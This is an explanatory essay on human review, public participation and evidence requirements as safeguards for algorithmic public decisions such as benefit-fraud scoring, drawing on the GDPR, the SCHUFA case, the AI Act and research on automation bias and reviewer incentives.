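# Human review, public participation and evidence requirements as safeguards for automated public decisions

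## What the three safeguards are and where they came from

Public bodies use algorithms to decide, or to help decide, who receives a benefit, whom to investigate and which defendants to release before trial. Such a decision about a person is an automated public decision if an algorithm makes it or substantially shapes it. The algorithm may be a machine-learning model, which derives its rules from past cases, or a set of fixed rules written by hand. Reformers commonly propose three safeguards. *Human in the loop* means that an official reviews the algorithm's output and can change it, before or after it takes effect. *Society in the loop* means that the people affected settle the values the algorithm should follow and check that it does. *Evidence-informed policymaking* means that a public body adopts, changes or ends a policy after weighing tested evidence about its effects together with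 values and law.

### One flagged claim

In an invented case, a woman with two part-time jobs claims housing benefit. The agency runs every claim through a fraud model, which compares declared income with tax records and produces a risk score, an estimate of how likely the claim is to be fraudulent. One of her employers reported her wages a month late, so the two income figures don't match and her claim scores 78 out of 100. The agency investigates every claim that scores above 70 and withholds payment during the investigation.

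A reviewer, the official who sees the recommendation and can accept or change it, could override it by calling the employer, discovering the late report and releasing the money. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, describes a similar case. When a welfare system finds income records that conflict with declared income, it should alert a person and, where necessary, hand the case over. The public could act earlier, on the rules of the scheme: which records the model may use, whether the agency may stop a payment before anyone has looked at the file, and why the cut-off is 70. An evidence requirement would make the agency show, before the model scored any real claim, that claims above 70 are fraudulent more often than claims picked at random, and keep checking this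 once the model was running.

The woman is a false positive, a person the model wrongly flags. A false negative is a fraudulent claim that the model lets through. Suppose the agency handles 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, and the model flags 1,000, including 150 of the fraudulent ones. There are then 850 false positives and 50 false negatives. If the agency raises the cut-off to 90, the model might flag only 300 claims, 100 of them fraudulent, with 200 false positives and 100 false negatives. The change spares 650 honest claimants but lets 50 more fraudulent claims through. Moving the cut-off can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, so the agency needs a better model or better data to reduce both.

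People who use the same system can disagree about whether they prefer false positives or false negatives. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) gives an example in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*. Suade Labs, which sells regulatory software to financial institutions, tuned its model to favour false positives. It learned from user research that some customers preferred false negatives, so it kept a person in charge of adjusting the model.

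The reviewer in the invented agency sees only the flagged files, so she can clear some of the 850 honest people who were wrongly flagged but can't catch any of the 50 frauds that the model missed. She can't judge from any single file whether sparing 650 honest people is worth missing 50 frauds. Nobody knows these figures unless the agency also investigates a sample of unflagged claims.

### From control rooms to benefit offices

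The word "loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with a target, switches the boiler on or off and measures again. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), by Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist then at the MIT Media Lab, traces what happened when people joined such systems. It begins with the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition of human supervisory control as a process in which one or more operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer", while the computer closes the control loop by itself, acting on the task through its own machinery.

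Sheridan's operator gives the machine its task, watches it and steps in when needed, but does not approve each movement. A text from HFES, the professional society for human factors research, divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. A benefits reviewer has a much narrower job. Other people planned and programmed the fraud model, often years earlier and sometimes in another organisation, and she monitors and intervenes one file at a time.

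The idea passed from control engineering into the study of human-computer interaction, where researchers built "mixed-initiative" interfaces in which the system chooses when to involve the user. The phrase then took on another meaning in machine learning, where people who label images for a training set are humans in the loop. Rahwan points out that anyone who marks an email as spam is one too. Their work improves the model but does not check a decision about anybody. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) distinguishes three lineages: in aviation, the person is there to prevent harm; in weapons, the person authorises a consequential act; and in machine learning, the person supplies training data. Proposals for public decisions borrow mostly from the aviation and weapons lineages, usually without acknowledgement.

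Lawyers came to human review for different reasons than engineers did. *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) examines the part that human dignity played in European data protection rules on automated decisions. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes an emerging legal right that Europe had adopted in its General Data Protection Regulation and that American law was moving towards, especially in criminal justice, although no jurisdiction had defined it precisely. Dignity is a reason for having a person decide even if the person is no more accurate than the machine, so it fits poorly with the engineering tradition, in which the operator is there to catch faults.

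Rahwan gives two reasons why a regulator would want a human in the loop. The first is that a person can identify and correct the system's misbehaviour, such as when a credit-scoring system rejects an adult because somebody mistyped her age, an error that a person might spot from the applicant's photograph. The second is that somebody can answer for the system when it does harm. People can then trust, he writes, that somebody would bear the consequences of mistakes and so have an incentive to keep them few. He thought it hard to see an alternative until somebody finds a way to punish algorithms. Rahwan also counts the programmers of a self-driving car as humans in the loop, although their loop is much slower and takes several years.

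Human review can provide accountability without correcting errors. An official who signs 300 files a day, for example, is easy to hold accountable but poorly placed to correct anything. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a site on constitutional law, notes that it remains unclear whether a human's mere presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic. Pairing a human with a machine does not guarantee correction either. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn policymakers about the "MABA-MABA trap", which is to assume that a hybrid system will combine the virtues of both. It may instead combine human slowness and bias with the machine's inflexibility. The name comes from old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

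### In, on and over the loop

A common definition of human in the loop requires only human input into the decision process "at some level". *Humanwashing* (2026) rejects this definition as too vague to be meaningful in practice. This criticism seems right, because an official who only typed in the claimant's address would meet the definition. Writers on oversight therefore distinguish between the positions a human can have in the process. The table is based on *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) and uses the invented benefit agency as its example.

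| Position | What the person does | In the benefit agency | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop | Approves each decision | No payment stops until an official agrees | Becomes rubber-stamping when there are too many cases |
| On the loop | Monitors and intervenes in exceptions | Payments stop automatically; an official can restart them | Depends on vigilance, which fades |
| Over the loop | Sets objectives and reviews overall performance | A manager sets the cut-off and reads the monthly error figures | Notices harm to individuals late |

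Usage of these terms varies. The PDPC treats "human over the loop" and "human on the loop" as synonyms, and adds "human *out of* the loop" for systems that nobody can override. According to *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), EU guidelines from 2019 include a human "in command", who keeps ultimate authority over the system. In everyday policy debate, people use "human in the loop" for both an official who must approve a decision and one who may intervene.

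Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that being "in the loop" differs in kind from being "on the loop". A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her, and on the loop if it would produce one anyway but she can prevent, modify or override it. A practical test is whether decisions still go out while the official is on holiday, which would mean she was on the loop rather than in it.

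*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) draws an uncomfortable conclusion from their taxonomy. Oversight in the proper sense is corrective, so it belongs with the person *on* the loop. Someone who must approve every output is a step in the process, and if she approves them routinely, she provides no oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, by contrast, calls in-the-loop control the strongest form. The two positions are closer than they look, because a veto over every decision gives a reviewer a great deal of power even if she never uses it.

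Output alone does not settle the matter either, because a reviewer who reads a file closely and rightly accepts the recommendation produces the same result as one who never opened it. Baum and Laux raise the case of a watchful person who deliberately does nothing, but leave its significance to a separate, normative analysis. The case is a practical difficulty for anyone studying real agencies, because a log of approvals looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the file.

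### Automation bias

Rubber-stamping, the approval of automated outputs without assessing them, can come from overwork or a manager's instructions. It can also come from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to take no action when the system gives none, without enough independent checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the standard definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Researchers in aviation and healthcare identified the problem long before current AI.

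Mosier and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into two types. In a commission error, a person wrongly follows the machine's recommendation, as when the reviewer stops the payment because the score is 78, even though she has the employer's letter in front of her. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a clerk processes a claim with an obviously forged payslip. Both are mistakes by the human rather than in the flagging, but commission errors let the model's false positives stand, and omission errors let its false negatives stand. An agency that sends its reviewers only flagged claims makes omission errors almost impossible to avoid.

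In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a more careful operator might not be the remedy. In her paper *Ironies of Automation*, which the EDPS quotes at length, she observed that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor whether it is working. The operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and Bainbridge called this an impossible task. A fraud reviewer is somewhat better off than a plant operator because she can spend an hour on a file and telephone people, if she is given the time.

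If an official accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it. The researcher Ben Wagner called this "quasi-automation". The European Data Protection Supervisor concludes that when officials rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it operated on its own.

### Machines in place of judges

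Doubts of this sort led to the idea of "society in the loop". In June 2016 Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, wrote on his website about a meeting of philosophers, clergy and technologists. Some participants had proposed that machines replace judges in certain decisions, such as setting bail and granting parole, because they thought machines could make them much more accurately. Ito cited a study which found that parole decisions depended on whether the hearing took place before or after lunch, though he noted that critics had disputed it. A philosopher and several of the clergy replied that having human judges was more important for society than getting the "correct" answer.

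Ito saw two ways to meet the objection. The first was to keep a human in the loop and let machines assist the judge. He thought this might work, but experience in medicine and flying suggested that people wrongly overrule machines often enough that it could sometimes make sense to stop them. The human might also become complacent and "just let the machine run the system". The second was for the public to train, test and audit the machine until people felt that it fairly represented their diverse values. Ito called this society in the loop, a phrase he had first heard from Rahwan, who had been polling the public on what self-driving cars should do in moral dilemmas.

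Ito's proposal may not satisfy the clergy, because they wanted a human judge and the public would still be training a machine. The system's legitimacy would be closer to that of an elected government than that of a judge. Ito also suggested that if people had enough control over a system, they might accept that the public, or the government on its behalf, was responsible for the damage it did. On Rahwan's account of the human in the loop, a particular person would have to answer for that damage.

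Rahwan published his own essay two months later and a journal version in 2017. He summarized the idea as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where SITL stands for "society in the loop" and HITL for "human in the loop". The social contract is the idea, taken from Thomas Hobbes and his successors, that a government is legitimate because the governed consent to it and can hold it to account. Rahwan argues that an algorithm that governs important parts of people's lives needs the same kind of consent.

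Rahwan thinks a single reviewer is not enough when a system affects many groups whose interests conflict. A pilot who watches an autopilot shares one aim with everyone on board, which is to land safely, so a human controller only has to check whether the system is achieving it. When interests conflict, Rahwan writes, society must agree on how to trade one value against another, such as security against privacy or one definition of fairness against another, and on who benefits and who loses. An expert in the loop has no special standing to decide either. In the fraud model's case, a reviewer with unlimited time and perfect judgement could clear every honest claimant whose case she saw, but she would have no authority to decide how many honest claimants should have to wait for review.

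Society in the loop runs more slowly than individual review. Rahwan compares it to public feedback on laws and regulations, and it requires ways to state values, negotiate trade-offs and verify compliance that few governments have built. He takes seriously an objection from the journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued in the 1920s that ordinary people cannot be informed about every policy question and should only check the use of state power, with help from experts who disagree in public. Rahwan accepts much of this argument but replies that experts can supply facts without being able to dictate what a society's values should be.

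### Informed by evidence, or based on it

Evidence requirements concern the facts behind a decision. They come from evidence-informed policymaking, which predates algorithms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines this in its 2020 report *Building capacity for evidence-informed policy-making* as a process in which governments consult multiple sources of information, including statistics, data, the best available research and evaluations, before they decide to plan, implement or alter a policy. The definition covers both switching on a fraud model, which implements a policy, and moving the model's cut-off from 70 to 90, which alters one.

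The World Health Organization compiled a glossary, *Evidence-informed policy-making*, because practitioners had no shared terms. A later OECD text, *Focusing on evidence-informed policymaking through a systemic lens*, explains why "informed" is preferred to "based". Evidence is only one factor in a policy, alongside principles, values and trade-offs between policy areas, which expertise alone cannot settle. A trial could show that the higher cut-off spares 650 honest claimants and misses 50 frauds, but not that the agency should adopt it. A parliament might also reject an accurate model because it uses records that the state should not be using for this purpose.

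The OECD's definition sets no standard that a policy must meet, so a ministry that reads an evaluation and ignores it has still consulted evidence. Evidence and public opinion also overlap more than the division of labour between experts and citizens implies, because the OECD counts surveys of citizens' views as evidence. An agency could poll claimants about its fraud model, file the results and give claimants no say. The policy scholar Ben Green proposes a stricter safeguard, institutional oversight, under which an agency would have to justify an algorithm with evidence and win public approval before using it.

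The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) states that human oversight is no substitute for sound design, and that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes should not go into production until its makers have fixed it. The checklist also suggests tracking how often officials override the system, which would turn reviewers' corrections into evidence about the model. How strictly the rule applies depends on what happens when the system flags a claim. In the invented agency, 15% of flagged claims are fraudulent, compared with 2% of all claims, so the model would be useful if officials used flags only to decide which files to read first. But this agency stops the payment as soon as the score passes 70, so 850 honest people go without their money until a reviewer reaches them, and by the EDPS's standard the model is not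 ready for use.

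## What the rules ask of the human reviewer

In many countries, the law would let the hypothetical benefit agency run its fraud model as long as a person took part at some stage. The rules differ on which stage that is and what she must be able to do. Few specify how anyone would check whether she did what was required.

### Forty-one policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on risk-assessment tools that American courts and child-protection agencies use. He found them by searching for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, reading academic papers and news stories, and gathering manuals, policies and court rulings on the American tools. He coded the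 documents inductively, grouping them by the principle each emphasised most rather than by categories fixed in advance.

The largest group consists of 20 laws and bills that restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Many follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Kenya and South Africa prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but give the people concerned certain protections. Twelve of the laws include a right to have a person review the decision afterwards and consider changing it.

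Another 14 documents stress human discretion. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS risk score for criminal defendants, acknowledged that its algorithm could make mistakes and encouraged staff to override it where their professional judgement differed. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. Officials with this kind of discretion can depart from the algorithm's result, but they can also accept it every time.

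The remaining seven documents ask for "meaningful" human input. Green finds three components in them, which together make up the standard of meaningful human involvement. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to override the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information herself without depending on the recommendation.

None of the seven defines a test for it. An agency that gives its officials two minutes per file can't tell from any of them whether that is enough, and neither can a claimant's lawyer. Green accepts that many legal standards depend on context, but he argues that this one is worth having only if at least some of its components improve decisions. He doubts that they do, because of experiments with reviewers.

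His counts are better evidence of which kinds of rule exist than of how common each kind is. Ten of the 14 documents on discretion concern American tools that he chose because they were controversial. Laws that copied the word "solely" from the GDPR are also not independent examples of its use.

### The GDPR and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. According to the EU's Court of Justice in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), this is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation breaks it even if the person never invokes her right.

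An organisation may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, she has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that an authorising law must guarantee these rights and also require the organisation to use appropriate statistical methods and keep the risk of errors low.

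The invented agency stops payments before anyone has opened the file. Losing housing benefit for several weeks is surely a significant effect, so all three conditions hold, and the agency would need a law that authorises the practice. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, mention fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise. The woman with two jobs could then send in her employer's letter, contest the stop and demand that an official look at her file, but she would be without her housing benefit while she did so. Green objects that such a right puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use it.

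The agency could try to avoid these duties by changing the software so that a payment stops only when an official clicks "confirm". On a literal reading of Article 22, the decision would no longer rest *solely* on automated processing, so the prohibition would not apply. The agency would not need an authorising law under Article 22, and the claimant would have no right under it to human intervention. Clicking through 1,000 flagged claims at a minute and a half each would take 25 hours, while investigating each for an hour would take 1,000 hours. Green points out that rules worded like Article 22 may therefore encourage organisations to add a superficial reviewer.

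Regulators anticipated this problem. The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's national data protection authorities, wrote in 2018 that oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The UK Information Commissioner's Office added in 2020 that a decision does not fall outside Article 22 merely because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. Both expected the reviewer to consider the recommendation alongside all other relevant information. On this reading, just clicking "confirm" does not change whether Article 22 applies.

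Guidance does not bind a court, though, and someone still has to prove that the official approved the stops without reviewing them. Her approval rate might help to show this. Only 15% of the hypothetical agency's flagged claims are fraudulent, so a careful reviewer with time to telephone employers would release most of them, and one who confirms nearly every stop is probably not reading the files. If the model's flags were right 95% of the time, the same approval rate would prove very little.

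### A score that counts as a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen*, which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case, closes a different gap. SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies banks with scores predicting whether consumers will repay loans. A bank refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

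SCHUFA argued that the score was only preparation for the bank's decision. On that view, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation of the logic, because it had decided nothing. The bank might owe her one but generally couldn't give it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges saw a risk that organisations would get round Article 22 in this way. They held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. Such a score is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

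A nominal reviewer at the bank therefore does not take the case outside the rule, because she acts only after the decision that matters has been made without human involvement.

Much depends on what "strongly" means. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and according to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), this finding is why the score counted as a decision. The judgment sets no threshold, so it is unclear whether a score that a bank follows in, say, 70% of cases would also count. The judgment also leaves open how much human review is enough, because everyone accepted that SCHUFA had calculated the score automatically.

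Its reach into the public sector is uncertain for another reason. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved. If a tax authority scored claimants and a benefit agency stopped payments based on the score, the case would closely resemble OQ's. An agency that both scores and decides has the information that the bank lacked, so that part of the reasoning would not apply. The other part, that a score which determines the decision has already affected the person, still would. EU lawmakers may also change the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) shows that in April 2026 they were still negotiating a proposal to amend it and several other digital laws.

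### Britain, Canada and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, a test regulators already used against rubber-stamping. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also lets organisations make significant decisions automatically without fitting one of the three exceptions, unless the decisions use especially sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

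The British statute still does not define "meaningful". A minister can now fill the gap that Green found by making regulations that specify when human involvement is or isn't meaningful. In principle, the new wording means that just clicking a "confirm" button is not enough, but it is still hard for a claimant to show what the official actually did.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal departments, bases its requirements on the stakes of a decision rather than the degree of automation. Departments assess their systems and assign each one to one of four impact levels. In the 2021 wording that Green quotes, departments may not make decisions with a "high" or "very high" impact without specific points of human intervention, and a human must make the final decision. The Treasury Board has since revised the directive but kept the four levels. Departments must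 also tell people how to challenge a decision.

The Canadian clause requires more than the GDPR does, because a person must make the final decision before anything happens to the claimant, whether or not the claimant asks for it. But it is weaker in that it does not require the official to be competent or to have looked at the evidence, so an official who signs whatever the system proposes appears to comply.

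In the United States, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, which sets stricter rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, binding or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable" for the use, and people affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply and are supposed to stop using systems that don't, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement with a written justification.

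A system can count as high-impact under the memorandum whether or not a person oversees it, so an agency cannot avoid the duties by adding a nominal reviewer. But "suitable" is even vaguer than "meaningful", and each federal agency decides what is suitable for its own system.

### The AI Act

The duties in the EU's AI Act also depend on what a system is used for. They apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. A provider can avoid the high-risk duties by concluding, for example, that its system performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must still register the system. This exemption would not cover the invented fraud model, because the model profiles individual claimants.

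The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, who builds the system, and the deployer, who uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the benefit agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

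Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the Act because it required users of a system only to follow the provider's instructions, with no direct duty to train the overseer or give her any authority. Article 26 as adopted fixes this. They also objected that, because the duties are split between provider and user, nobody is responsible for the human and the machine as one system, and this objection still applies. Even if the provider delivers a well-designed override function and the agency appoints a trained official, neither has an explicit duty to work out how many files she can properly read in a day, although a court might infer one from the word "support" in Article 26.

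American railway regulation, which Crootof and colleagues offer as a better model, is far more specific. Designers of systems that stop trains automatically must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, give her adequate warning before she has to act, and use no more than seven colours on her display. Companies must record their assumptions about how operators will perform, so that somebody can check them later. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits, because regulators accept such burdens to prevent deaths, and crashes are easier to measure than unfair decisions.

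The AI Act's most concrete rule on human review concerns remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches passers-by against a list of wanted people. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because an officer who knows that a colleague has already confirmed a match is more likely to agree. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are the fields where governments have most reason to use the technology.

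These duties are not yet binding. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the postponed duties as those in chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which include Articles 14 and 26. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, migration and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. According to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, the main reason for the delay was that the technical standards against which organisations would have to show compliance were not ready.

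Cooley also lists 2 August 2030 as the compliance date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. In the Act as adopted in 2024, that date applied to systems already in use before the duties began, and it probably still does. If so, a benefit agency that buys a new fraud model in 2028 would have to comply at once, while one that has run the same model since 2025 could wait until 2030.

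Even when the AI Act applies, it will not entitle the woman with two jobs to have a person reconsider her claim. She will be able to complain to a supervisory authority and ask the agency to explain the part the system played in its decision. Her right to human intervention will still come from the GDPR.

### What a reviewer needs in order to be effective

The rules largely leave agencies to work out what competence, authority and support mean in an office. The EDPS goes further than any of the rules in its 2025 paper on human oversight, which expressly offers no legal interpretation. It treats oversight as meaningful only if the person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. An official who reads every file carefully but never improves a decision would fail this test, even though they would satisfy most of the legal texts.

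The paper takes four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The system must let the reviewer intervene and override it. She needs access to the information required to evaluate its output, which in the fraud case means the wage records behind the score, not just the score of 78. She needs agency, meaning that she can actually depart from the recommendation when appropriate. She also needs "fitting intentions", meaning that she must want the decisions to be fair and not just want to clear her queue.

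A manager can stop a reviewer from using her judgment without changing her formal powers. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but according to the EDPS, they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

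None of the rules described here tries to regulate the reviewer's intentions. But the EDPS says an employer shapes those intentions through targets, deadlines and the way it treats staff who disagree with the system. Although an inspector can't examine a reviewer's motives, she can examine the targets and deadlines the employer sets.

Several of the paper's suggestions are practical enough to write into a rule. The reviewer could record her own judgement before she sees the system's recommendation, which makes the recommendation less likely to sway her. Her training could include real cases in which the system was wrong. Two officials could assess the same file, either one after the other or in parallel without knowing each other's answer. The EDPS thinks the parallel method reduces the influence of the first judgement, and the AI Act's requirement of separate verification seems closest to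 this method.

Airport security software inserts fictional weapons into the X-ray images that screeners examine, at unpredictable intervals, and tells them straight away whether they caught the item. A benefit agency could do the same by placing files with known answers in its reviewers' queues. That would keep the reviewers alert and provide evidence that a log of approvals lacks, because an official who confirms a planted error has shown that she wasn't checking. Agencies could instead have staff review a sample of decisions afterwards, but the EDPS warns that this happens after the harm and doesn't help people whose cases fall outside the sample.

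### Nine reasons to have a person there

All these conditions assume that the reviewer is there to make decisions better. Crootof and colleagues point out that lawmakers rarely specify what they want the human to do, and that better decisions are only one possible aim. They identify nine roles, which can overlap:

- corrective: she fixes factual errors, allows for unusual circumstances or counteracts bias;
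- resilience: she takes over or shuts the system down when it fails;
- justificatory: she gives the person affected reasons for the decision;
- dignitary: she deals with the claimant as a person and not as a data record;
- accountability: she carries legal or moral responsibility, or, on a more cynical view, takes the blame for somebody else;
- stand-in: her presence demonstrates that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, whether or not it works;
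- friction: she slows the system down;
- "warm body": she keeps a job that a machine could do;
- interface: she helps people to use the system, for instance by entering their answers and translating its jargon.

To correct an error, the reviewer must be able to change the result. She doesn't need that power to justify a decision, but she does need to understand how the system reached it.

A law that requires only that an official be able to override the fraud model lets her correct errors but doesn't ensure that she can justify her decisions. Under such a law, the reviewer in the invented agency can release the money of the woman with two jobs. But when the reviewer withholds a man's payment and he asks why the system flagged him, she can't tell him, because her screen shows only a score of 83 and the law requires nothing more. He then can't tell whether the model misread his tax record or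 whether he should accept the outcome.

A law that provided only for an official to explain each decision would have the opposite flaw. The official could tell the woman with two jobs exactly why the model had flagged her claim, which is all the law would require, but could not release her money because the computer system blocked it.

The existing rules mix these roles. The GDPR's right to intervene and contest is mainly corrective, but it also reflects a concern for dignity. Crootof and colleagues similarly read the draft AI Act's oversight requirement as partly corrective and partly dignitary. The Canadian clause on final decisions, read by itself, best suits accountability, because a named official always makes the decision. An agency that complies with one of these rules may therefore have a reviewer who does one job properly but cannot do another that the public assumes she is doing.

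### The rules side by side

| Rule | When it applies | What the human must do | What the affected person can do | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | Be available to intervene on request | Obtain human intervention, give her view, contest, complain to a regulator | In force |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Be available to intervene on request | Receive information, make representations, obtain human intervention, contest | In force |
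| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk system | Monitor, with the training and authority to disregard outputs or stop the system; two people verify remote biometric matches | Ask for an explanation, complain to an authority | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2021 wording) | Federal decision with a high or very high impact | Make the final decision | Use existing routes of challenge, which the department must explain | In force, since revised |
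| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a high-impact federal decision | Provide oversight "suitable" for the use | Seek human review and appeal, where appropriate | In force; agencies had until April 2026 to comply |

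## The argument that a person who bears the consequences makes fewer mistakes

An official who expects to answer for a wrong decision has a reason to open the file before she signs it. Rahwan relies on this when he says that the person in the loop, knowing that she will bear the consequences of mistakes, has an incentive to keep them few. He states the idea in a sentence and doesn't argue for it. For it to hold, four things have to be true:

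- somebody will in fact bear consequences when the system makes a mistake;
- she can foresee this when she decides how carefully to work;
- careful work reduces mistakes;
- she controls the outcome, so that noticing a mistake lets her prevent it.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. An agency that audits old files without telling its staff will punish some employees, but the audits won't make anyone more careful beforehand. Advisers in Poland's job centres could notice that the algorithm had put someone in the wrong category, but some of their managers prohibited changes.

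The accountable person does not have to be the reviewer. In Rahwan's slower loop, the programmers answer for what the system does. They have more control than any reviewer, because correcting one line of code changes the result in every later case. But they are less able to foresee how the consequences will affect them. A claimant may win her appeal three years after the agency bought the model, and by then the person who chose the training data may well have changed jobs.

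Bearing the consequences can also mean suffering the harm. If the benefit agency wrongly stops a payment, the woman with two jobs can't pay her rent, while the reviewer gets a reprimand at most. She has by far the stronger incentive to get the decision right, but she doesn't make it, and Rahwan's argument is about the reviewer. A pilot makes the decisions and would die in a crash along with his passengers, so nobody has to design a penalty to make him want to land safely. The reviewer's incentive depends on penalties, which can be too small or apply to the wrong mistakes.

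### When checking is worth the reviewer's while

Take a reviewer who weighs only her own costs and benefits. All the figures in this example are invented. A careful check costs her c in time and effort. It saves her from a penalty only if the recommendation is wrong (probability p), she would catch the error by checking (d), and the agency would trace a missed error to her (q). If the penalty is L, careful checking pays when

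p × d × q × L > c.

Let c be 10, d 0.6 and q 0.1. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, the penalty must exceed 10 / (0.05 × 0.6 × 0.1), or about 3,333. If the agency buys a better tool that is wrong only 0.5% of the time, the penalty must exceed about 33,333. In euros, that is an increase from roughly a month's pay to roughly a year's. The better tool weakens the reviewer's incentive even though the rest of her job is unchanged. In the fraud example, where 85% of flagged claims are honest, a penalty of about 196 would be enough.

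Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result, building on earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. In their model, an employer pays workers for accuracy in checking an AI system's output. If pay is proportional to the number of correct answers, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complex accuracy-based schemes, such as a bonus for a high overall score, also require higher pay as p falls, but their proven minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. For a risk-neutral worker, that minimum rises by about 77% when the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, while the minimum for proportional pay rises tenfold.

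Yin and colleagues allow bonuses but not fines, so their result is about the cost to the employer. A penalty that an agency rarely imposes costs it almost nothing, but there is a limit to how much it can lawfully and decently take from an official over one missed file.

The example may understate the penalty needed with the better tool, because it holds d constant. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. If d fell to 0.3 when errors became rare, the penalty would have to exceed about 66,667.

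Switching to the better tool can still leave people better off, even if reviewers then have little incentive to check its work. In 10,000 files, the tool with a 5% error rate makes 500 errors, and a careful reviewer catches 300 of them, leaving 200. The better tool makes only 50, even if nobody checks. This can change if the better tool brings more work with it. *Flow-by-Flow* gives an example in which better screening halves a review agency's error rate, but AI also triples the number of applications, so the agency approves 50% more harmful ones than before.

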